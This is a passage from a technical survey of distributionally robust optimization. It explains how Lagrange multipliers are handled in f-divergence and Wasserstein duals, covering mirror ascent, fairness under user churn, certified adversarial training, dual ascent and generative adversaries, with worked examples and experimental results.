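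The problem is specific to learning $\lambda$. In the CVaR dual, $\lambda$ cancels out, and Levy and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent on $\theta$ and $\eta$ needs on the order of $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ gradient computations, regardless of dataset size. For the chi-square penalty with $\lambda$ held fixed, it needs on the order of $1/(\lambda^2\epsilon^2)$, which is manageable for a moderate $\lambda$ but too many for a tiny one.

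Later work on KL sets mostly keeps the dual and holds $\lambda$ away from zero by some other means. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (2022) confines it to an interval that starts at a positive $\lambda_0$, though the constants in its guarantees still depend exponentially on the problem's parameters. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a fixed number $\kappa$, for numerical stability, so that the divisor is $\lambda+\kappa$:

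$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/(\lambda+\kappa)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The divisor is now always at least $\kappa$. This is the exact dual of a slightly different problem, in which the adversary must stay inside the ball and its objective is also reduced by $\kappa$ for each unit of divergence it uses.

### Mirror ascent and exponentiated gradient

Namkoong and Duchi's own solution was to drop the dual and return to the game between the model and the adversary's weights $q$. They update both with a variant of *mirror descent*, which generalizes ordinary gradient steps.

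An ordinary gradient step for the adversary can be written as a small optimization problem. From the current weights $q_t$, it moves to the weights that maximize

$$s_q\sum_i q_i\ell_i-B(q,q_t),$$

where $s_q$ is the step size and $B$ is half the squared Euclidean distance. The solution adds $s_q\ell_i$ to each weight and then projects the result back onto the allowed set, meaning that it takes the nearest allowed point. Mirror ascent keeps the formula and replaces $B$ with another measure of distance, a *Bregman divergence*. To build one, choose a convex function $\psi$ and let $B(q,q_t)$ be the gap between $\psi(q)$ and the tangent to $\psi$ at $q_t$.

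If $\psi$ is half the squared norm, the result is the ordinary projected step again, as the Princeton lecture notes *ORF523* (2013) point out. If $\psi(q)=\sum_i q_i\log q_i$, the negative entropy, $B$ is the KL divergence and the step becomes multiplicative:

$$q_{t+1,i}=\frac{q_{t,i}\,e^{s_q\ell_i}}{\sum_j q_{t,j}\,e^{s_q\ell_j}} .$$

This is *exponentiated gradient*. (If the new weights fall outside the ball, a projection measured by $B$ follows.)

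On the losses 0, 1, 2 and 5, starting from equal weights, an ordinary step with $s_q=0.2$ gives weights of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8. An exponentiated step with $s_q=0.5$ gives 0.06, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.69. These are the worst-case KL weights at $\lambda=2$ from the previous section, because a single exponentiated step from equal weights is the same calculation with $\lambda=1/s_q$. Later steps start from the current weights, so the adversary builds up its weights gradually. Sagawa and colleagues later used the same multiplicative update for group weights in neural networks.

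Exponentiated gradient never sets a weight to exactly zero, while the ordinary gradient step did so twice. This matters for an algorithm that uses the weights as sampling probabilities.

### The two-player loop

Updating all the weights exactly would again take a full pass over the data at every step. Namkoong and Duchi borrow a device from bandit problems, named after the gambler who sees only the payoff of the slot machine actually played. Each round has four steps:

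1. Draw one example $I$ with probabilities $q_t$.
2. Compute its loss and form an estimate of the whole loss vector, $\hat\ell_I=\ell_I/q_{t,I}$, with zeros everywhere else.
3. Move the weights by mirror ascent using $\hat\ell$, and project them back onto the divergence ball.
4. Move the model along the gradient of $\ell_I$ alone, with step size $s_\theta$.

At the end, the algorithm returns the average of the models it has visited.

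The division in step 2 makes the estimate unbiased. Example $i$ is drawn with probability $q_i$, and its entry is then $\ell_i/q_i$ and otherwise 0, so the average entry is $\ell_i$. With equal weights on the four losses, drawing the last one gives the estimate (0, 0, 0, 20), and averaging over the four possible draws gives the original losses, (0, 1, 2, 5). Step 4 needs no weighting, because drawing examples with probabilities $q_t$ already gives the weighted gradient on average.

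The division, however, makes the average of $\hat\ell_i^2$ equal to $\ell_i^2/q_i$, which is large when $q_i$ is small. An example with loss 2 and probability 0.01 gives an estimate of 200 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. This replaces the blow-up at small $\lambda$ with one at small $q_i$, and most of the technical work in the paper goes into controlling the new one.

The main tool is the choice of $\psi$, which Namkoong and Duchi match to the divergence. It should get steep as a weight approaches zero, so that weights rarely get that small, but a very steep $\psi$ makes the Bregman distances large. For KL they use the negative entropy and subtract 1 from the losses, which they assume lie between 0 and 1. The shift doesn't change which weights are worst, because the weights sum to one. It ensures that $\hat\ell$ is never positive, so the factor $e^{s_q\hat\ell_i}$ is at most 1 however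 small $q_i$ is.

For chi-square, which lets weights reach zero, they change the uncertainty set so that every weight must be at least a small fixed fraction of $1/N$ and the weights no longer have to sum to one. The algorithm rescales the weights when it draws an example.

### Why the error is two regrets

The convergence proof is short enough to give in outline. Let $(\theta^*,q^*)$ be a saddle point and write $\ell(\theta)$ for the vector of losses. For each round $t$,

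$$q^*\!\cdot\ell(\theta_t)-q_t\cdot\ell(\theta^*)=\underbrace{q_t\cdot\ell(\theta_t)-q_t\cdot\ell(\theta^*)}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{q^*\!\cdot\ell(\theta_t)-q_t\cdot\ell(\theta_t)}_{\text{adversary}} .$$

Summed over $T$ rounds, the model's part is its *regret*, the extra loss it incurred compared with playing $\theta^*$ in every round. The adversary's part is also a regret, the gain it missed by not playing $q^*$ in every round. Because the losses are convex, the gap at the averaged model and averaged weights is at most the sum of the two regrets divided by $T$.

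The model's regret is the usual one for stochastic gradient descent. If the losses change by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the parameters lie within distance $R$ of the start, it grows like $RL\sqrt T$. For the adversary with KL, Namkoong and Duchi prove a bound that, for a ball of radius $\rho$, reads

$$\frac{\rho}{s_q}+\frac{s_q}{2}\,NT .$$

The first term is the distance the weights may have to move from uniform, divided by the step size. The second is accumulated noise. The factor $N$ arises because the squared estimate for example $i$ has expectation $\ell_i^2/q_i$, and the sum of these expectations weighted by $q_i$ is $\sum_i\ell_i^2$, which can be as large as $N$. The best step size, $s_q=\sqrt{2\rho/(NT)}$, gives a regret of $\sqrt{2\rho NT}$.

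If the radius is $\rho=c/N$ for a constant $c$, then $N$ cancels, the regret is $\sqrt{2cT}$, and the whole method needs on the order of $(R^2L^2+c)/\epsilon^2$ rounds to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. That is comparable to ERM, and each round uses the gradient of a single example.

Radii of order $1/N$ suit the confidence bounds of the previous section, which guard only against sampling error. In their later paper, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong distinguish this from robustness to a shifted distribution, which needs a radius that stays fixed as $N$ grows. With a fixed $\rho$, the number of rounds is of order $(1+\rho N)/\epsilon^2$ according to Levy and colleagues, so it again grows with the size of the dataset. They call this rate optimal for radii up to about $1/N$, but worse than that of full passes over the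 data once $\rho$ is around 1 or more.

The largest dataset in the 2016 experiments had 723,969 training examples. With that many examples and an accuracy of 0.1 on losses between 0 and 1, the KL bound requires 10,000 rounds for the adversary's regret alone when $c=50$, and 72 million with a fixed radius of 0.5.

Duchi and Namkoong's later paper uses fixed radii. In its experiments, on datasets of roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand examples, they went back to full gradient descent instead of using the bandit method. At every step they found the exact worst-case weights by bisection, which locates a number by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

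### Projecting a million weights in twenty steps

Even for small radii, projecting back onto the ball is still an obstacle. The estimate $\hat\ell$ changes only one weight, but the projection changes all of them, and doing this directly takes time proportional to $N$.

The chi-square case avoids this problem. The projection pulls every weight toward $1/N$ by the same factor and raises any weight that falls below the floor to the floor. The Lagrange multiplier on the projection's radius constraint determines that factor, and the algorithm finds the multiplier by bisection. Each trial value requires the count, sum, and sum of squares of the weights above a cutoff.

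Namkoong and Duchi keep the weights in a balanced binary search tree, which stores numbers in sorted order so that any of them is about $\log_2 N$ steps from the top. Each node also stores the three quantities for the branches below it, so a search down the tree collects the totals above any cutoff. Since the projection treats all weights above the floor alike, the tree can record it as one multiplication and one addition that apply to everything, without rewriting any entries. Drawing an example, changing its weight and projecting each take on the order of $\log N$ operations, and $\log_2 N$ is about 20 for 723,969 examples. This is why they claim that the robust objective takes little more computation to optimize than ERM.

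The algorithm still uses a multiplier on the radius, but computes it from exact sums instead of by following a noisy gradient.

### What the experiments measured

In their 2016 experiments, Namkoong and Duchi train linear classifiers. On synthetic data with 2,000 examples, 500 features and 10% of the labels flipped, they compare the bandit method with full-batch gradient descent and with a commercial interior-point solver applied to the dual. The solver finds accurate solutions but scales poorly, and full-batch descent does quite well at this size.

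The Reuters corpus, with 723,969 training documents and 47,236 features, is a better test of the idea. On it, the bandit method quickly gets to within about 2% of the best robust loss, but full-batch descent eventually overtakes it. This pattern is common for stochastic methods. A 2% gap is often small enough for a classifier, but it may be too large for a confidence bound, because at these radii the bound differs little from the average loss.

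A third dataset, Adult, has 32,561 census records for predicting whether a person's income exceeds a cutoff. The comparison on both Adult and Reuters is with ERM. The robust objective was above the test loss, as an upper bound should be, but minimizing it did not produce a better classifier than ERM, at least in the version that went to review. One NIPS reviewer wrote that ERM clearly beat the robust solution on both loss and error. Another objected that the new method ran with its best step size while its competitor used a slower line search. The published paper says that all methods use the best tuned step sizes.

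The experiments support the claim about speed at radii of order $1/N$, but they provide little evidence about models that must perform well when the mix of data changes.

### Minimizing over λ by hand

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, did need large radii. They wanted a model that works for every group of users without knowing who belongs to which group, and they eliminated $\lambda$ before training.

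In the formula for $J$, hold $\theta$ and $\eta$ fixed and write $A=\mathbb{E}[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]$. The terms that contain $\lambda$ are $A/(2\lambda)+\lambda(1+2\rho)/2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{A}{1+2\rho}},$$

and at this value the two terms are equal, each $\tfrac12\sqrt{(1+2\rho)A}$. Adding them and $\eta$ gives $F(\theta,\eta)=\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{A}+\eta$, the single-threshold formula of the previous section. For the original losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 at $\rho=0.4375$, the expression for $\lambda$ gives 2, the same multiplier that came out best in the table there.

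Nothing in $F$ blows up near $\lambda=0$ any more, but the square root still biases small-batch estimates. For the same losses at $\eta=0$, the true root is $\sqrt{7.5}=2.74$. Over the six possible batches of two different examples, the average squared loss comes out right at 7.5, but the average of the square roots is only 2.44. (How much such errors matter for real batch sizes became clear in 2020.)

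Hashimoto and colleagues avoid the square root by holding $\eta$ fixed while the model trains. With $\eta$ fixed, minimizing $F$ over $\theta$ is the same as minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big],$$

because a square root, a positive factor and an added constant don't change where the minimum is. This is a plain average, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent works on it without any bias. Examples below the threshold have no effect, and an example above it pulls on the model in proportion to its excess. A very low threshold gives something close to ERM. A threshold above every loss gives a gradient of zero, so the model stops learning.

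An outer loop then searches over $\eta$. After each training run it computes $F$ once on all the data, where the square root is not a problem. For convex losses the best achievable $F$ is a convex function of $\eta$, so a binary search finds the global optimum. The radius is used only in this outer loop. The search needs one training run per candidate threshold, and Levy and colleagues note that the paper gives no bound on the total computation. For neural networks the convexity argument doesn't hold, and $\eta$ has to be tuned like any other hyperparameter.

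### Keeping minority users

If a group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, its distribution weights each example at most $1/\alpha$ times as heavily as the full data distribution does. The group's distribution therefore lies inside a chi-square ball around the full data distribution, and the robust loss over that ball is an upper bound on the group's loss, whichever examples belong to the group. Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, defining chi-square without the factor of one half.

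That radius is larger than the argument requires. The relative weights average one and never exceed $1/\alpha$, so their average square is at most $1/\alpha$, and a radius of $1/\alpha-1$ is enough. For $\alpha=0.2$ this is 4 instead of 16. The paper's factor in front of the square root is also the one for the other chi-square convention. Together, the larger radius and the mismatched convention make the factor 5.74, when 2.24 would be enough. The bound is still valid but looser, and its optimal threshold is higher, so training concentrates on fewer examples than it should for a 20% group.

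Their application is a service that retrains on data from its own users. People who get poor results leave, so the next training set contains fewer of them, and the next model serves them worse. In a small example, two equally large groups want the answers $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is the squared error. Each round, a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays and a constant number of new users join. The answer 0 is fair to both groups, and it is the ERM solution while the groups are exactly equal in size. If one group grows to 51%, ERM moves to 0.02, which lowers that group's loss and raises the other's, and the larger group makes up 51.1% of users in the next round. The imbalance grows by about 10% per round. Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general condition for this instability and show that a fair starting point does not protect against it.

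In a simulation with two groups of equal initial size, they repeatedly trained a linear classifier while users left in proportion to the error rate. The best classifier for either group alone is right only half the time on the other. Under ERM, one group shrank and its accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. Training with a fixed threshold of $\eta=0.95$, the optimum for $\alpha=0.2$, kept accuracy at about 0.8. It still gave 75% accuracy for a group that made up 1% of the data, much less than the 20% assumed by $\alpha$.

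For their second test, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets, in mixtures of African-American English and Standard-American English, with either ERM or DRO. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each retyped ten tweets from one of the two groups using one of the predictors, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. A live service would have cost too much, so the researchers used the 1,000 responses in the same model of users joining and leaving. For the minority group, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the majority.

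The survey answers come from real workers, but the long-run figures are simulated, and the workers typed tweets assigned to them, not their own. The minority group ended up happier than the majority, which the training loss did not predict. The workers' comments suggest that they valued completions of slang more than those of common words.

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could create a high-loss group that looks just like a neglected minority. They also advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the examples it singles out may not match the groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

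## 2017 to 2026: Wasserstein sets, with the multiplier fixed or learned

The methods in the previous two sections only reweight the training examples, so they do not protect against an input that resembles the training data but matches none of it, such as a photograph with a faint pattern added to fool a classifier. A Wasserstein set covers such inputs because its adversary moves the data. The radius again has a Lagrange multiplier, written $\gamma$, but it causes a different difficulty from $\lambda$.

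### The dual when the data can move

Let $c(z,z_0)\ge0$ be the cost the adversary pays to change the input $z_0$ into $z$, with $c(z_0,z_0)=0$. A *coupling* of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is a plan for turning one into the other, which fixes how much of the probability at each point of $Q$ goes to each point of $P$. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M\in\Pi(P,Q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z_0)\sim M}\big[c(z,z_0)\big],$$

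where $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all couplings. A common cost is the squared distance between the two inputs, with an infinite cost for changing the label, so that the adversary can alter a picture of a cat but cannot call it a dog.

The worst case over a ball of radius $\rho$ around the training distribution $Q$ has a dual with a single multiplier:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{z_0\sim Q}\big[\phi_\gamma(z_0)\big]\Big\},\qquad \phi_\gamma(z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

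The function $\phi_\gamma$, called the *robust surrogate*, is the maximum of the loss minus a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of transport, taken over the points the adversary can reach from $z_0$.

One direction of the duality takes two lines to prove. By the definition of the supremum, $\ell(z)\le\phi_\gamma(z_0)+\gamma c(z,z_0)$ for every pair of points. Averaging over the optimal coupling gives $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\le\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]+\gamma\rho$ for every $P$ in the ball and every $\gamma\ge 0$. The hard part is proving that this bound is tight at the best $\gamma$. In 2015 Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn showed how to turn Wasserstein problems into ordinary finite ones for a limited class of convex losses, and Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved the dual in much greater generality. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity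 with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (2025) restates their conditions: the loss need not be convex, but it must have a finite average and be upper semicontinuous (it may jump up at a point but not down), and the cost must be lower semicontinuous and zero only when the input doesn't move.

The f-divergence dual needed a second multiplier, $\eta$, to make the weights sum to one. The Wasserstein dual doesn't need $\eta$, because each training example keeps its probability of $1/N$ and only its location changes. The objective is an average over examples, but each term now contains a search over all possible inputs.

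A small example shows how the multiplier $\gamma$ relates to the radius. Take the loss $\ell(z)=z^2$, two training inputs at 1 and 3, and a transport cost of half the squared distance. The average loss on the training inputs is 5. The adversary moves each input $z_0$ to the point that maximizes $z^2-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(z-z_0)^2$, which is $z=\gamma z_0/(\gamma-2)$.

| $\gamma$ | Where the adversary moves 1 and 3 | Average transport cost | Average loss there |
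|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 and 3.6 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 2 and 6 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 and 9 | 10 | 45 |
| 2 or less | without limit | infinite | infinite |

The third column gives the radius corresponding to each multiplier $\gamma$. At $\gamma=12$, the average surrogate is 6, so the dual gives $12\times0.1+6=7.2$, which matches the loss at the moved points. The surrogate becomes infinite at $\gamma=2$, the curvature of $z^2$.

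### Fixing γ above the curvature of the loss

For a neural network, the maximization inside $\phi_\gamma$ generally has many local maxima, and gradient ascent may stop at any of them. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoided this by fixing $\gamma$ instead of prescribing the radius. They minimize the average surrogate, which is the penalized form of Wasserstein DRO.

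Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so the loss has a curvature of at most $L$ in every direction. The cost $c(z,z_0)$ is half the squared distance, which has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so $\ell(z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$ has a curvature of at most $L-\gamma$. If $\gamma>L$, this function is *strongly concave*, meaning that it curves downward everywhere by at least $\gamma-L$. It then has a single peak, and each step of gradient ascent reduces the remaining distance to that peak by at least a constant factor.

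The speed of the inner maximization depends on how far $\gamma$ exceeds $L$. The objective's downward curvature lies between $\gamma-L$ and $\gamma+L$, and the number of ascent steps needed grows with the ratio of the upper bound to the lower. This ratio is 3 at $\gamma=2L$ and 21 at $\gamma=1.1L$.

The training loop has three steps:

1. Draw a training example $z_0$.
2. Starting from $z_0$, run gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$ to find a perturbed example $\hat z$.
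3. Update $\theta$ with the ordinary gradient of the loss at $\hat z$.

By Danskin's rule, the gradient of the surrogate is the gradient of the loss with the perturbed example held fixed, which justifies the last step. Strong concavity also makes the maximizer unique and limits its movement to at most a constant times $1/(\gamma-L)$ per unit of change in $\theta$. The surrogate is therefore smooth in $\theta$, though less so as $\gamma$ decreases toward $L$.

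Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the robust objective falls as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, even when the loss is not convex in $\theta$. Non-robust training of non-convex models usually has the same rate. Stopping the inner search early leaves an error that does not shrink with $T$ and is proportional to the search's inaccuracy and to $1/(\gamma-L)$. Each training step still includes several steps of gradient ascent, and their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

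The argument works only if $L$ is finite, which it isn't for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero. For ReLU networks the exact inner search is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect none exists. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the corner with a curve.

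### The certificate, and the radius read off afterwards

The dual bound holds for any $\gamma$, including one picked by hand, so a model trained with a fixed price still comes with a guarantee for every radius. With high probability over the draw of $N$ training examples,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi_\gamma(z_i)+\epsilon_N,$$

where $P_0$ is the true distribution and $\epsilon_N$ allows for sampling error. The right-hand side, which anyone with the trained model and its data can compute, is a *certificate of robustness*.

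The certificate is tightest at one radius. After training, find the perturbed version $z_i^*$ of each training example and average the costs:

$$\hat\rho=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N c(z_i^*,z_i).$$

At this radius, the first two terms exactly equal the worst-case loss on the training data. In the small table, someone who fixes $\gamma=12$ learns afterwards that the radius was 0.1.

The sampling term is the weak part of the certificate because it grows with the number of parameters. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use with deep networks, and they leave it out of their plots. They also give a version that avoids the term by applying the dual bound directly to a set of test examples. This bounds the loss under any attack on those examples with cost at most $\rho$ per example, but it doesn't extend to new examples.

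### What fixed-price training achieved

The first experiment used points in a plane, with two classes separated by a ring. Small networks trained by ERM or by the fast gradient method, a one-step form of adversarial training, learned asymmetric boundaries. The new method learned a symmetric boundary with ELU units, but its boundary was still asymmetric with ReLU units.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues compared their method with ERM and three kinds of adversarial training. All five models had at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images. Their model, trained with a fixed multiplier, made the fewest errors on images altered by attacks. They set $\gamma$ to about 0.37, which made the inner problem strongly concave at 98% of the training images. At the other 2%, gradient ascent may miss the global maximum, and a certificate computed from its result would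 then be too low.

They also trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action. The robust version perturbs the next state in an unfavorable direction, with a penalty weighted by $\gamma$. The table lists the average episode length over 1,000 trials, with episodes capped at 400 steps.

| Environment | Ordinary Q-learning | Robust Q-learning |
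|---|---|---|
| As in training | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

This is a large gain on physical changes that were absent from both controllers' training. The robust controller was compared only with the non-robust one, because the other adversarial methods need a fixed perturbation size, which has no clear equivalent in this setting.

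The guarantees hold only for modest levels of robustness. When Sinha and colleagues halved $\gamma$ on MNIST, the inner problem lost strong concavity for over 10% of the images, and the differences between the methods became harder to see. Their method did worse than standard adversarial training against attacks with large budgets, especially attacks that limit only the largest change to any pixel. The theory does not suit that kind of limit, because a penalty on the largest change does not add downward curvature in every direction. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that at large radii their method is a heuristic like the others.

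### Learning γ for a chosen radius

A trainer who does want a particular radius can treat $\gamma$ as a variable. The derivative of the dual with respect to $\gamma$ is $\rho$ minus the average transport cost the adversary is currently paying, so a descent step with step size $s$ is

$$\gamma\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\gamma-s\,\big(\rho-\text{average transport cost}\big)\Big).$$

The multiplier $\gamma$ rises when the adversary goes beyond the radius and falls when it stays inside. If the inputs lie in a bounded region, the derivative with respect to $\gamma$ is also bounded, which avoids the blow-up that ruins gradient descent on $\lambda$ in the f-divergence dual. But $\gamma$ may drift below $L$, where gradient ascent may fail to find the worst input.

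Several groups learned the multiplier along with the model. *Learning while Respecting Privacy and Robustness to Distributional Uncertainties and Adversarial Data* (Sadeghi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) trained image classifiers against a Wasserstein ball by a primal–dual method and reported little extra computation. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning* (Frogner, Claici and colleagues, 2019) updated the model and the transport multiplier together by stochastic gradient descent. It also found that the radius one would want is often useless, whichever optimizer is used.

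DRO's guarantee covers future data only if the ball contains the future distribution. Frogner and colleagues trained a Wasserstein-robust logistic regression on 20 labeled cases of breast cancer. As they widened the ball, the model's highest confidence on any input fell to 0.5, which means equal probability for both classes, at a radius far smaller than the distance to the test data. The model performed best on the test data at a radius of about 1% of that distance. When they made the ball just wide enough to contain the true distribution, the classifier gave both classes equal probability on all but one of their datasets, even with 1,000 labeled examples.

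So in practice a Wasserstein radius chosen for good test performance acts as a regularizer and gives up the original guarantee. The ball is too wide because most of the distributions in it are unrealistic. Frogner and colleagues remove distributions whose inputs do not resemble a pool of unlabeled data, and get useful classifiers at radii large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution. But each gradient then requires a search over all the labeled examples.

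Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study robust overfitting, in which a model resists attacks on its training examples much better than attacks on new ones. They enlarge the Wasserstein ball with a KL term to allow for sampling error and report that this considerably reduces the gap.

### Dual ascent on the constraint violation

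The radius that a fixed multiplier corresponds to depends on the model, as it does for f-divergence sets. In the small example, let the loss be $(\theta z)^2$ and keep $\gamma=12$. At $\theta=1$ the radius is 0.1. At $\theta=2$ the curvature is 8, the adversary moves the inputs to 3 and 9, and the radius is 10. Beyond $\theta\approx2.45$ the worst case is infinite. A value of $\gamma$ that works for one network or dataset is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

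Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, raise the same objection to a different multiplier. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean (unaltered) images, and a common remedy is to add a clean-data term to the objective with a fixed weight. The right weight depends on the task and takes expert tuning. Standard learning theory also bounds the error of the weighted sum on new data, not of each term, so clean accuracy may be poor even when the total is good.

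Their reply is to state the requirement as a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]\le b .$$

Here $\Delta$ is a fixed set of allowed perturbations, the same for every image, and $b$ is the highest clean loss the trainer will accept. The multiplier $\nu$ belongs to the clean-loss constraint, not to a Wasserstein radius. The Lagrangian adds $\nu$ times the excess $\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;x,y)]-b$ to the robust loss, and the algorithm minimizes it over $\theta$ while maximizing it over $\nu$:

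1. For each image in a batch, take several noisy gradient-ascent steps on the logarithm of the loss to find a perturbation $\delta$.
2. Take a gradient step for the model on the robust loss plus $\nu$ times the clean loss.
3. Set $\nu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\nu+s_\nu(\text{clean loss}-b)\big)$, where $s_\nu$ is a step size.

The last step is *dual ascent*. The constraint violation is the slope of the dual function, so adding a multiple of it to $\nu$ moves $\nu$ in the direction that increases the dual function. In a training run that Robey and colleagues plotted, the clean loss started above its limit and $\nu$ rose. After several epochs the clean loss satisfied the constraint and $\nu$ fell, which shifted the optimization toward robustness.

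The noise in the first step comes from a result about the inner maximum. Robey and colleagues replace the single worst perturbation with a distribution over perturbations. When a constraint limits how concentrated that distribution can be, the one that maximizes the expected loss has density $[(\ell-\mu)/\kappa]_+$ for some threshold $\mu$ and scale $\kappa$. Chi-square DRO weights training examples in the same truncated linear way. Sampling from this distribution exactly is hard, so they sample with probability proportional to the loss, using gradient steps with added noise.

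The experiments used CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs in ten classes, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/255. Attack accuracy is the accuracy on test images after 20 steps of gradient ascent have altered each one. TRADES and MART are earlier methods of adversarial training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8 | 48.1 |
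| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| MART | 78.9 | 49.8 |
| Dual ascent, $b=0.5$ | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| Dual ascent, $b=0.8$ | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| Dual ascent, $b=1.0$ | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| Same method, $\nu$ fixed at 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Same method, $\nu$ fixed at 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

Robey and colleagues conclude that the strong results rely on updating $\nu$, but their numbers only partly support this. Fixing $\nu$ at 0.1 gives better accuracy than dual ascent with $b=0.5$, both on clean images and under attack. Compared with dual ascent at $b=0.8$, it is 1.4 points better on clean images and 0.6 points worse under attack. Compared with $b=1.0$, it is 4.3 points better on clean images and 2.2 points worse under attack, and they tried no fixed value below 0.1. Much of the gain over the older methods therefore seems to come from the noisy perturbations.

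The better argument for dual ascent is that a trainer can choose $b$ before training by deciding how much clean loss is acceptable, whereas nobody knows in advance what $\nu=0.1$ will do. The accompanying theory builds on *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020). It shows that at the best $\nu$ some minimizer of the training objective nearly satisfies the constraint on new data, provided the model class is rich enough and each loss generalizes on its own. It does not show that gradient descent on a neural network finds that minimizer.

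### Letting a generative model play the adversary

Frogner and colleagues used unlabeled data to exclude unrealistic distributions. Two papers from 2026 exclude them by using a generative model as the adversary, which limits it to distributions the model can produce. Both methods need a multiplier to keep the generator close to its starting point, and both update the multiplier by projected descent.

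Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, use a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, or a variational autoencoder, which compresses data and reconstructs it. Write $\psi$ for the generator's parameters and $P_\psi$ for the distribution it produces. The adversary solves

$$\max_\psi\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_\psi}[\ell(\theta;z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\psi)\le\rho,$$

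where $J$ is the generator's reconstruction loss on the real data and $\rho$ is a budget for that loss. Limiting $J$ also limits, up to constants, the KL divergence of the training distribution from the generated one. In an ordinary KL ball the two distributions have the opposite roles. The swap matters because the generator may now produce inputs absent from the training data, provided that it still covers the real ones.

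The adversary subtracts $\mu J(\psi)$ from its objective and updates the multiplier with $\mu\leftarrow\max(0,\mu+s_\mu(J(\psi)-\rho))$. The loss depends on $\psi$ only through the generated samples, so Wen and Yang train the generator with reinforcement learning, using the loss on each sample as the reward. They then train the model $\theta$ on a new set of generated examples.

Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead measure distance on the outputs, using the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport distance that can be estimated from samples and differentiated. The trusted generator can therefore be a black box that only returns samples, and the adversary is a second generator that must stay within a Sinkhorn radius of it. The multiplier's update has the same form, with the measured divergence in place of $J$.

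Both papers prove that the inner maximization converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ multiplier updates, and the proofs are nearly the same. Let $F(\psi)$ be the expected loss under the generator, $D(\psi)$ the quantity under constraint, and $\psi^*$ the best generator that satisfies the constraint. If $\psi_k$ is the *exact* maximizer of $F-\mu_kD$, then

$$F(\psi^*)\;\le\;F(\psi^*)+\mu_k\big(\rho-D(\psi^*)\big)\;\le\;F(\psi_k)+\mu_k\big(\rho-D(\psi_k)\big).$$

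The shortfall in round $k$ is at most $\mu_k(\rho-D(\psi_k))$. The average of these terms is the regret of the multiplier against a multiplier of zero, and the standard bound for projected descent gives

$$F(\psi^*)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^KF(\psi_k)\;\le\;\frac{B\,\mu_1}{\sqrt K},$$

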